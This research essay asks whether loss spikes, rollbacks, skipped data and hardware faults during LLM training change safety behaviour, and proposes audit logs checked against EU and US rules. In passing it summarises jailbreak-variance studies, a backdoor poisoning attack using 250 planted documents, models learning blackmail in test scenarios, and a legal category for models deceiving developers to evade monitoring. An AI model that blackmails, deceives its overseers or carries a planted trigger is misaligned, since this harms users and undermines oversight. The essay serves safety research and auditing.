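Language models also seem to diverge early in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with five different seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. By step 256, the models had learned little more than how common each word is, so their predictions were very similar. Between step 256 and step 2,000, which is only 1.4% of the way through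 a Pythia run, they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, even though every model was getting better at predicting text.

After that, the predictions slowly became more similar again. The larger models converged faster, and the smallest hardly converged. By the end, the models made similar predictions for common words and grammatical words like "the", but their predictions for rare words differed more than before training began. A disturbance that changes the course of a run is therefore more likely to show in rare cases than in ordinary text.

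Models do not always become less sensitive to disturbances with more training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task, the checkpoint with the most pre-training was the most sensitive. They saw signs of the same effect when they fine-tuned an OLMo model on mathematics problems. A fault or restart at the start of fine-tuning may therefore matter more than one late in pre-training.

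Kwok and colleagues also found little or no relation between barrier size and the distance between two sets of weights in fine-tuned language models. The steady weight drift that Ma and colleagues found on defective machines is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

### How much models differ by seed

A difference between a model that went through an event and one that did not means little unless it is larger than the differences that arise without any event. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues measured these differences by training with ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. Within each size, average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs.

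Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (share of identical answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was about 0.5 between seeds. If each question has four choices and the models pick each choice equally often, they give the same answer on about 62% of questions.

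For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the starting weights.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 points |
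| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 points |

A drop of one point after a loss spike would be far outside the normal range on HellaSwag but unremarkable on HumanEval, where it amounts to fewer than two problems. The spread would probably be somewhat larger if the data order had also varied. The MMLU figure is little use here because the models' scores were still close to what guessing among four choices would produce.

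### Refusal, bias and misaligned answers

The most detailed evidence on safety-relevant behaviour concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that word a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-weight models, trained from three random seeds on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in different orders, producing 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each of these models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each prompt succeeded.

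The table shows how strongly these success rates correlate between two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts work equally well on both, apart from a constant shift or scaling. Chang and colleagues corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 responses.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same text and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
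| The same text, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the seed | 0.779 |

The most relevant result for training events comes from separate runs with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the original runs twice on their own GPUs, with identical starting weights and data order. The two repeats differed only through small variations in GPU arithmetic, yet their correlation was just 0.851. For the same training text, the correlation was 0.985 between models from one run and 0.814 between models with different seeds. Variations in arithmetic alone therefore lowered the correlation nearly four fifths as much as changing the seed did.

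Unless training is deterministic, even an uninterrupted run could have produced any of several different models, and an ordinary restart adds one more small source of variation. A restart late in the run should also matter less than these figures suggest, because the runs with and without it share all the training before that point. However, Chang and colleagues did not test runs that separate halfway.

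The choice of training text explained 49% of the variation between models in the jailbreaks' average success rate, the pre-training run 32% and the order of the safety training 19%. The success rate on a single model typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for its training text. When two models came from different runs on the same text, the same one of the 91 attack templates worked best on both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when they came from the same run.

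The program that classified the responses missed many refusals. It counted 53% of the jailbreaks as successful, but Chang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 28% after checking against human labels. When they labeled responses from four models themselves, they still found a clear difference between runs. They also found the difference in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but larger models may behave more consistently.

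Other measures of safety are harder to interpret. Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds in PolyPythias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly made tests rather than real differences in bias.

Fine-tuning also adds variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests across the seeds. Some of that variation comes from randomness in generating the responses rather than in training.

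Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally, is even less certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one set of runs in which three seeds gave misaligned answers at rates of 4.5%, 6.3% and 7.3%. The uncertainty range for the 7.3% rate is 1% to 14.5%, so the seeds may not really differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the same phenomenon, uses one seed per setup and states that its error estimates leave out variation between seeds.

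### Whether spikes leave lasting damage

The two outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs were also the only two with loss spikes. Both had 410 million weights, and their final scores on at least one test were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If spikes and scores were unrelated, the chance of the same two runs standing out on both counts would be 1 in 1,225.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the final predictions of the 410-million-weight models. The two runs with spikes differed much more from the other seeds in their predictions than those seeds differed from one another. The damage therefore lasted until the end of training and was visible in both the average scores and the predictions.

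The spikes may not have caused the low scores. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked statistics of the weights during training, such as their size and variance, and found that both runs had begun to differ from the other runs long before their scores fell. An underlying instability may have caused both the spikes and the low scores, in which case rolling back to just before the spike would not have solved the problem.

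Experiments that remove the suspected cause are more informative. In *SPAM* (2025), setting unusually large gradients to zero improved the final perplexity of a model with 60 million weights. Those gradients coincided with small bumps in the loss, not severe spikes, so even mild disturbances may make the final model worse. But the experiment measured only how well the model predicted text, and a larger model with other safeguards might not benefit.

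Severe spikes can also ruin a run. Wadell and colleagues warn that if nobody notices and corrects a spike in their chemistry models, training continues but the model fails to converge. But developers often let training continue after a short spike, and the *K2-V2* team rolled back only when it saw wide ones. In *K2-Horizon*'s largest run, most first-phase spikes were on erased branches, so the finished model never learned from them.

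None of this research shows a spike improving a model. Kwok and colleagues came closest to finding a benefit. In their work on image classifiers, combining the predictions of an original and a disturbed network worked better the more the two differed. This requires keeping both networks, which developers of large language models do not normally do.

#### The K2-65B checkpoints

The release of K2-65B, an open model with 65 billion weights from the LLM360 project, lets outsiders compare the same large model with and without a spike. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls a spike benign if it hardly affects the model and malignant if it does lasting harm. Most of the model's spikes were benign, which the researchers think is because a spike usually comes with a very large gradient, which clipping shrinks, so the model changes little. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps and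 included steps with small gradients, which clipping does not shrink. These long spikes were destructive in the team's tests.

Two major malignant spikes occurred, and the team rolled back both times but kept the damaged checkpoints. According to LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2*, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team resumed from checkpoint 160, and a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints. For every checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also published the normal checkpoint with the same number. *K2 Spike 1* lists ten checkpoints from the first spike, every second one from 160 to 178.

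The main stage of training had 360 checkpoints over 1.4 trillion tokens, or one about every 3.9 billion tokens (more than 900 steps). If the checkpoints during the first spike were equally far apart, that spike lasted over 30,000 steps, about 9% of the main stage. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' statement that they let training continue for only "a few steps" after each spike.

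No published study appears to have used the paired checkpoints to test how the spikes affected the model's behaviour. A researcher could give both checkpoints in a pair the same safety training and compare which jailbreaks work on each. This would show whether the two models differ, but not how much of the difference is due to the spike. Two normal continuations from checkpoint 160 would also differ, and the published checkpoints can't show by how much because LLM360 released only one such continuation.

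The release may also be hard to build on. Liu and colleagues report that a checkpoint takes more than 100 GB. The weights alone take 130 GB in a 16-bit format, while a checkpoint with optimizer state would take about 900 GB at BLOOM's 14 bytes per weight. The published files therefore probably contain only the weights, in which case anyone who continued training from them would have to rebuild the optimizer's running averages.

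### Missing, planted and final text

When engineers skip batches after a spike, they change the data the model trains on. Research seems to conflict on whether small amounts of data matter, because removing examples often fails to remove a trait, but adding a few hundred documents can create one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied unwanted traits in Gemini models, including blackmail in test scenarios and denial that the current year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Ai2's OLMo models. The model acquired both traits when Gemini had written the responses, but not when the researchers used the original OLMo responses.

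The team then looked for the prompts that mattered for each trait. For the confusion about dates, these were prompts that mention dates, and for blackmail, prompts that involve role play. Each group was only about 5% to 10% of the data. Using OLMo responses for that group and Gemini responses everywhere else prevented the trait, but deleting the group had almost no effect. The team thinks related behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap, but is not sure whether this happens because the model generalizes from milder versions of the behaviour or for some other reason.

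Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three seeds for each setup. The attack worked at every size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

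The two results are compatible. The planted documents all taught the same unusual response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so no other text contradicted them. Gemini still acquired the traits without the deleted examples because the rest of the data also taught them.

Skipping batches is similar to deleting examples, but it should usually have even less effect than the deletions in Google DeepMind's experiment. That team deleted the examples most closely connected with a trait, while skipping usually removes a nearly random sample. In K2-Horizon's largest run, even 40 skips of 500 batches each would remove only about 4% of the text, or 11 of 250 planted documents. That could prevent the attack if there were just enough documents for it to work, but otherwise the model would still learn the response. However, Google DeepMind studied fine-tuning, and removing text from pre-training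 may work differently.

A mistake that repeats text is more like planting documents, because it gives some documents extra influence. Souly and colleagues did not test whether showing 125 documents twice works as well as showing 250 different ones. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour, so the timing of an error probably matters as well as its size.

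Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the effect of timing. They took a model with one billion weights that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies further, each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios and criticism of unsafe answers. All six copies then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals. At that point, they scored within about one point of each other on refusal, ability and following instructions.

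The researchers next trained all six versions to prefer more helpful answers, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version that had ended with web text and by 24.0 in the one that had ended with safety text. The versions also differed when the researchers used reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead. So two models can score alike on standard tests and still respond differently to later training.

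The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when another 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The effect also shrank as the last portion became smaller relative to everything before it.

| Tokens before the last portion | Last portion, compared with earlier text | Refusal preserved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
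| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle result is uncertain because its standard deviation across three seeds was 4.5 points. But Lu and colleagues also found a clear effect from a portion of about 0.1% when they kept the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the last portion to 50 million tokens. The effect nearly vanished at 5 million tokens.

Skipping 500 batches in the K2-Horizon run would also affect about 0.1% of the text, but Lu and colleagues replaced a mixture with text from a single source. After a skip, training normally continues with the same mixture, so the effect should be much smaller. Skipping would be riskiest in a late stage that uses a small amount of specially chosen data, because a few hundred batches could be a substantial share of it.

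Lu and colleagues trained each version on its last portion only once and used three seeds only for the later stages, so some of the difference between the web and safety versions could be ordinary variation between runs. A version that ended with differently filtered web text lost about as much refusal as the first web version, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### An experiment that could settle the question

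A convincing test would compare many runs that share a history up to the event:

1. Researchers choose a checkpoint that contains the full state of the run.
2. They continue training from it many times without the event, allowing the order of the later data to vary.
3. They continue it equally many times with the event, such as 500 skipped batches or a burst of wrong gradients.
4. They give all the resulting models the same post-training and the same tests.
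5. They compare the average difference between the two groups with the spread within each group.

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. If results within a group have a standard deviation of σ and each group contains n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. For a true difference of one standard deviation,

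σ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7

so each group needs about 16 runs. A t-test, which allows for the fact that researchers must estimate σ from the same runs, raises this to 17.

The last column of the table assumes the spread in jailbreak success that Chang and colleagues found between single models, 3.4 percentage points.

| Size of the effect | Runs in each group | Change in jailbreak success |
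|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4 | 6.9 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 3.4 points |
| Half a standard deviation | 63 | 1.7 points |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 252 | 0.9 points |

Runs that branch late in training may differ less than runs with different seeds. If their standard deviation were half as large, an effect of one standard deviation between seeds would be two standard deviations between branches, and a handful of runs per group would be enough to detect it. Researchers who test 20 behaviours at the 5% level should expect one false positive even if the event has no effect, so they should choose the main test in advance.

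Researchers cannot decide which runs will have a natural loss spike, and comparing runs that happened to spike with runs that did not would have the same weakness as the PolyPythias evidence. Researchers would instead have to cause spikes in one group of runs, for example by briefly raising the learning rate. Skipped data and injected faults are easier to assign. A study of rollbacks would also have to apply the engineers' rule for accepting a new attempt, because retrying until the loss looks good selects among possible models.

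Comparing averages could still miss changes in particular cases. Chang and colleagues' correlations suggest a more sensitive test. If an event pushes every model in the same direction, the set of jailbreaks that work should be more similar among the affected models than between them and the undisturbed models. If the event only adds random variation, that set should vary more among the affected models than among the undisturbed ones. Using 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could match a model with the other model from its pre-training run, out of 75 runs, 98% of the time. Comparing whole response patterns might therefore take fewer runs than comparing averages, though nobody has worked out how many.

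The computation needed rises quickly with the size of the model. Chang and colleagues put each of Madaan and colleagues' runs at about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU, so 32 such runs would take 480,000 GPU-hours. Continuing K2-Horizon's largest model 32 times from step 199,500 to the end of pre-training would take about 18 times as much computation as the original pre-training run. No developer is likely to use that much to study one event. Continuing all 32 branches for only 1,000 steps each would take 7% of the original run's computation, but would show only the immediate effect.

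Medium-sized models are a more realistic place to start. Souly and colleagues were able to resume a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from the middle of its training because its developers had published the code, checkpoints and optimizer states. Running 32 branches for 2,000 further steps each would take about 45% of the computation of one full Pythia run. The experiment wouldn't show how well its result applies to frontier models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions become more similar across seeds, but their largest model had only 410 million weights.

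## Logging for safety audits

Nobody has run such an experiment on a large model, so there is no proof yet that rollbacks, skipped data or hardware faults make models less safe. For now, the case for logging them depends on what an auditor could learn from a log and how much of this information developers already have to keep. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't mention any of these events by name.

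### European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering them. Article 53, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the "training and testing process" and give the documents to regulators on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, how the provider selected its data, training time, and "other relevant details related to the training".

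Which events belong in this documentation is open to interpretation. Changing the optimizer mid-run is arguably a key design choice, and skipping 500 batches after a loss spike is arguably a way of selecting data. A rollback with no other change, or a hardware fault, could count only as another relevant detail, and the provider is the first to judge what is relevant.

Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency chapter applies to all providers, and its safety and security chapter only to the few with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) asks signatories to keep every version of their documentation until ten years after a model's release and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidents,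 but it doesn't clearly require a record that the developer can't rewrite.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key design choices. K2-Horizon's largest run had 40 rollbacks, so even if its developers had used all 600 words on rollbacks, they would have had 15 words for each.

The form also requires the total computation, the training time in days and the number of chip-days. An auditor who knew the normal speed of the chips could use these figures to detect that a run lost time. For example, they would notice that OPT-175B took about twice as long as its computation required, but couldn't tell why.

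The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers of the most advanced models to write a risk report that includes a high-level description of how they developed the model. They must update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A hardware fault discovered after release could require an update if it cast doubt on earlier safety tests.

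Signatories must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of infrastructure or theft of the model's weights, and analyse their root causes. A training fault could cause a serious incident, though it isn't one in itself, and a provider with no record of the fault would have trouble including it in the analysis. The chapter requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk management, but they can wait to compile this information until the regulator asks for it, and the relevant checkpoints may be gone by then.

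### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing the model, they must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require a description of the training process.

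Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly by the harm they cause. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so weight corruption from a faulty GPU would hardly ever qualify. One category, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If engineers discovered such behaviour during reinforcement learning and rolled the model back, they would have to report the deception but not the rollback.

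The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident and requires the same published information, but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to make rules under the act, so more detailed duties could follow.

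Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This matters for logging because a log does little for public safety if no outsider has a right to read it. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

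| Rules | Rollback | Skipped data | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | If relevant to the training process | Arguably, as data selection | If relevant to the training process |
| EU Code, safety chapter | If it undermines the risk assessment | If it undermines the risk assessment | Same, or if it contributed to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No |

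### Voluntary disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on what they disclose. Its December 2025 edition has indicators for data, computing power and development methods, but CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that these don't cover restarts, rollbacks or faults. The closest ones concern the length of the final training run and the stages of development, and a company could earn both points without mentioning any interruptions. Google earned the point for stages by naming three, but it didn't disclose the length of the run.

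Google also withheld the amount of computation, arguing that the figure could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. But its Gemini 2.5 report discloses how often its software confirmed hardware corruption, so Google apparently considers a fault rate less sensitive than the amount of computation.

System cards sometimes disclose training errors. Anthropic reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that transcripts from its own research on deceptive models had entered the pre-training data. An early version of the model sometimes produced details from the fictional scenario in those transcripts. This error was more clearly connected to behaviour than any published loss spike, but training had continued normally, so a log of interruptions would not have included it. Such a log would also have missed the test questions in Marin's mathematics data until the team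 discovered them and rolled back the run. A log for safety auditors should therefore include known data errors even if they never interrupted training.

### What a log entry would contain

In the invented 2,000-step run that illustrated erased branches, the second rewind went from step 1,100 to step 500. Its log entry might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
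|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 3, 14 May 2026, 03:20 UTC |
| Stopped at | Segment 2, step 1,100 |
| Trigger | Loss rose from 2.1 to 6.8, as at the same step in segment 1 |
| Action | Rollback, start of segment 3 |
| Resumed from | Segment 1, step 500, checkpoint hash 9f3a…c21e |
| State restored | Weights, optimizer state, data position, random-number state |
| Newly erased | Segment 1, steps 501 to 1,000; segment 2, steps 1,001 to 1,100 |
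| Data skipped | Batches 1,090 to 1,110, not used later |
| Settings changed | Learning rate lowered from 0.0003 to 0.0002 |
| Machines and code | No change |
| Decided by | On-call engineer, after an automatic alarm |
| Reason | Resuming from step 1,000 without changes had failed |
| Last checkpoint on erased branch | Segment 1, step 1,000, hash 41d7…08be, kept for one year |
| Result, added later | Passed step 1,100 without a spike |
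| Hash of entry 2 | c605…7b19 |

An auditor needs the exact data range because batch and step numbers no longer match after a skip. The engineers skipped 21 batches, so from step 1,090 on, each batch number is 21 higher than its step number. The segment numbers and hashes distinguish checkpoints that share a step number, as two in K2-Horizon's run probably did.

The last field, a hash of the previous entry, makes the log harder to rewrite. Changing entry 2 would break its match with the hash in entry 3. The developer could recalculate all the later hashes, but if it had already sent one of them to an outside party, that party could detect the change. The hashes protect entries only after the developer writes them, so they can't prevent it from writing a false entry or leaving one out.

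The log entry for a silent hardware fault should give a range of steps. If engineers find a faulty GPU at step 9,000 and it last passed a reliable test at step 6,000, they should mark the 3,000 steps in between as possibly affected. The entry should also identify the machine and describe how they confirmed the fault. For reinforcement learning, the log should include the version of the scoring program and whether training used any attempts from an erased version of the model.

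### Tracing a model through its log

An auditor could first check whether the released model matches its claimed history. The hash of its weights should match the hash logged for the final checkpoint. The auditor can then trace each segment to the checkpoint it started from, back to the newly initialized weights. Post-training or conversion to another number format changes the hash, so the log needs entries for these stages too. If a company offers its model only as an online service, the Commission's form accepts the service's web address instead of a hash. An auditor would then need access to the servers to know which weights the company uses.

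The same chain shows whether earlier safety tests still apply. Suppose the developers in the example tested the checkpoint from step 1,000 for dangerous abilities. The second rollback erased that checkpoint, so the results come from a model that isn't an ancestor of the released one. The two models may well behave alike, but the developers should repeat any test that a release decision depends on.

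Tracing when a behaviour first appeared is harder. K2-Horizon kept one checkpoint about every 5,000 steps, which makes about 90 for the 450,000 steps of its largest pre-training run. If a behaviour appears once and then stays, an auditor can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Seven tests narrow the change to one interval of about 5,000 steps. But abilities can disappear and return, as some test scores did in the K2-Horizon runs. Many safety-relevant behaviours also appear only after post-training, so the auditor would have to give each checkpoint the same post-training before testing for them.

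Even then, a rollback in the same interval as a change would be weak evidence that it caused the change. The first phase of that run had 29 rollbacks in 42 such intervals. If they had been spread at random, half of all intervals would have contained at least one. By the same calculation, 86% would have contained a spike on the accepted trajectory. The real shares are probably lower because the events cluster, but an auditor who looked for an event near a change would often find one by chance. The log is more useful for choosing what to test, for example by continuing training from the earlier checkpoint several times with and without the event.

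### Checking a log by repeating training

Matching hashes don't prove that the claimed data and settings produced a checkpoint. To check this, someone has to repeat part of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes an earlier method called proof-of-learning, which lets developers prove that they own a model. The developer saves the settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints. A verifier picks a checkpoint Wᵢ, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with the developer's own checkpoint. The developer passes if

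‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε allows for small differences in rounding. Researchers later found ways to forge records that passed the original test.

Shavit addresses a harder problem, in which a government has to verify a developer that may be hiding a forbidden training run. This developer knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit therefore proposes adding evidence from the chips, whose built-in software would save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. The developer would later have to present a training transcript (settings, data and checkpoints) that leads to exactly those weights. To protect trade secrets, the developer would initially hand over only hashes of the transcript, and the verifier would check the contents on an isolated cluster that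 both sides trust.

Rollbacks complicate this scheme, because a random snapshot can come from an erased branch. The example run computed 2,700 steps, of which 700 were on erased branches, so 26% of snapshots would match nothing in the final model's history. An honest developer would need transcripts of the discarded segments to explain those snapshots, and would appear to be hiding something if the record covered only the accepted trajectory.

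Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their settings and data order by storing a hash of them before training. This makes forgery much harder, since nobody can know in advance what weights the chips will record. But engineers break the commitment when they skip batches or lower the learning rate. They could make a new commitment each time before resuming training, and use the log entry to explain it. Shavit notes that reinforcement learning raises a more basic problem, because the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

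*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) builds on the same idea and reports defences against all the published attacks on proof-of-learning. Its method requires developers only to store the transcript, fix the data order and save the seeds. If training skipped some data, the transcript would have to contain the order actually followed, so a log of skips would be part of the proof.

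Rounding differences remain a problem because they grow with every repeated step, so longer segments need a larger ε. A larger ε leaves more room for forgery, and the check may also accept models that differ in important ways. Repeats of a run with the same seed, data and starting weights have produced models with noticeably different vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to remove these differences instead of tolerating them. The developer computes in a more precise format than the model needs and rounds every intermediate result, which removes most small differences between GPUs. If one GPU computes 2.3001 and another 2.2999, both round to 2. But 2.4999 and 2.5001 would round to different numbers, so the developer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds in the same direction.

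The developer also stores hashes of the weights in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. If the auditor's final hash matches the developer's, every checkpoint matches. Otherwise, the auditor can follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,800 checkpoints, this takes 11 levels. The procedure requires the auditor to repeat the whole run, which Shavit considers unworkable for large models because it takes as much compute as the original training. Auditors could presumably apply the method to single segments. Fully reproducible software, like that of the small OPEN-1B model, would also allow exact comparison without a rounding log.

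Silent hardware faults limit what an auditor can conclude from rerunning a training segment and comparing results exactly, because a healthy machine won't repeat the original error. The rough estimate for Gemini 2.5 was that 0.06% of steps might be corrupted, and Google had confirmed a quarter of that. If the remaining 0.045% were spread at random, a segment of 250 steps would have an 11% chance of containing at least one undetected error, and a segment of 5,000 steps would have an 89% chance. A mismatch would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Repeating the segment on other machines could show that the developer's result was wrong, but not whether the cause was a faulty chip or a false record.

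The number of segments to repeat depends on how much of the history might be false. If a share f of segments is false and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A run of 450,000 steps has 1,800 segments of 250 steps each. To have a 90% chance of finding a false segment, an auditor would need to check 22 random segments if 10% were false, and about 230, or 13% of the run, if 1% were. Even the larger sample would probably miss a single false segment. A log of rollbacks helps the auditor choose which segments to check. Repeating the first 250 steps after each of 40 rollbacks would take 10,000 steps, or 2.2% of the run. This would check how training resumed after each reported rollback, but the auditor would still need a random sample to look for unreported changes.

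No transcript can show that a developer didn't also train another model in secret. Shavit's proposal for finding hidden runs relies on inspecting the chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a PaLM-sized run within 30 days of its end. An auditor who only wants to understand one released model can use a run log without these inspections, but would need them to prove that the record of a company's training is complete.

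### Cost and usefulness

The best practical argument for logging is that the basic record takes very little storage or work. At two kilobytes per entry, 500 entries take up one megabyte, and the hashes of 1,800 checkpoints add less than 60 kilobytes. The training software already has most of the information, so engineers need only add their reasons.

Opponents of logging can fairly object that the text of the log isn't the main burden. An auditor can repeat a segment of training only if the developer has kept the checkpoints. At BLOOM's 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of K2-Horizon's largest model would take 5.25 TB. Keeping all 1,800 would take about 9,500 TB, while keeping one every 5,000 steps would take about 470 TB. Deterministic training may also slow a run, and lawyers may want to review every entry. Shavit warns that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than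 a 20% one.

The amount of storage needed depends on what the log is for. A developer can record every rollback and save every hash without keeping every checkpoint. Keeping two full checkpoints per rollback, the one from which training resumed and the last one on the erased branch, would take 420 TB for 40 rollbacks. That is a lot of storage, but the developer could delete most of it after an audit.

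Supporters also argue that nobody can reconstruct a run later without a record, because engineers forget why they made decisions and staff leave. If a model causes harm two years after its release, investigators may want to know whether anything unusual happened during its training. A log could also help them rule out causes, for example by showing that a behaviour existed before a suspected hardware fault.

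The argument against logging these events is that most of the record would be noise. Most spikes are short, most restarts change only the rounding, and no published experiment connects these events to dangerous behaviour in a large model. An auditor might spend weeks on a dramatic series of rollbacks when the real problem was in the reward program. A log without such events could be even more misleading, because a model can learn something dangerous without a loss spike.

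This is a strong reason not to use the number of rollbacks as a safety score, which would also encourage engineers to train through a spike or classify a rollback as a routine restart. It is a weaker argument against keeping the record, because researchers can't learn which events matter if developers record them only after something has gone wrong. Comparable logs from many runs would at least show which events are common, and therefore which coincidences to expect.

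### Secrecy and honesty

A detailed log can reveal a developer's learning rate, data order, cluster size and failed ideas. Competitors could learn from failed optimizers as well as successful ones. Google argues that detailed information about training data could help attackers manipulate it, and a list of skipped batches might provide some of that information.

These are good arguments against making every log public, but they are less convincing against a confidential audit. The EU rules already require regulators to protect trade secrets, and California's SB 53 lets developers redact them from published documents if they keep the full version for five years. An auditor could also read the log on the developer's premises or use Shavit's isolated cluster. Outside researchers still couldn't check the auditor's conclusions or compare many runs. Publishing counts and definitions, as K2-Horizon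 did, would partly make up for this.

Another objection is that developers would write their own logs, so a dishonest developer could leave out whatever looked bad. Hash chains don't solve this, and neither do penalties that cover only certain statements. For example, SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, but that wouldn't clearly cover a false learning rate in a private log.

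Self-reported records can still be useful if an auditor can check them against other evidence. The number of chip-days limits how many steps a cluster could have computed. Billing records and repair tickets can show unreported interruptions, and rerunning segments of the training can expose misreported settings. To hide an event, a developer would then have to falsify several records consistently. These comparisons don't help with faults the developer never noticed, so a log should also describe which checks were running. A report of no silent faults is much stronger evidence if the software compared results throughout the run than if it only monitored the loss.

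### Whether testing the finished model is enough

The most fundamental objection is that an auditor should care about what a model does, whatever happened during its training. A model that helps users build weapons is dangerous even if its training was smooth, and 40 rollbacks don't make a model dangerous if it behaves safely. Tests can detect bad behaviour even when no engineer noticed its cause, while a log covers only known events. Working on the log also takes time away from testing the model.

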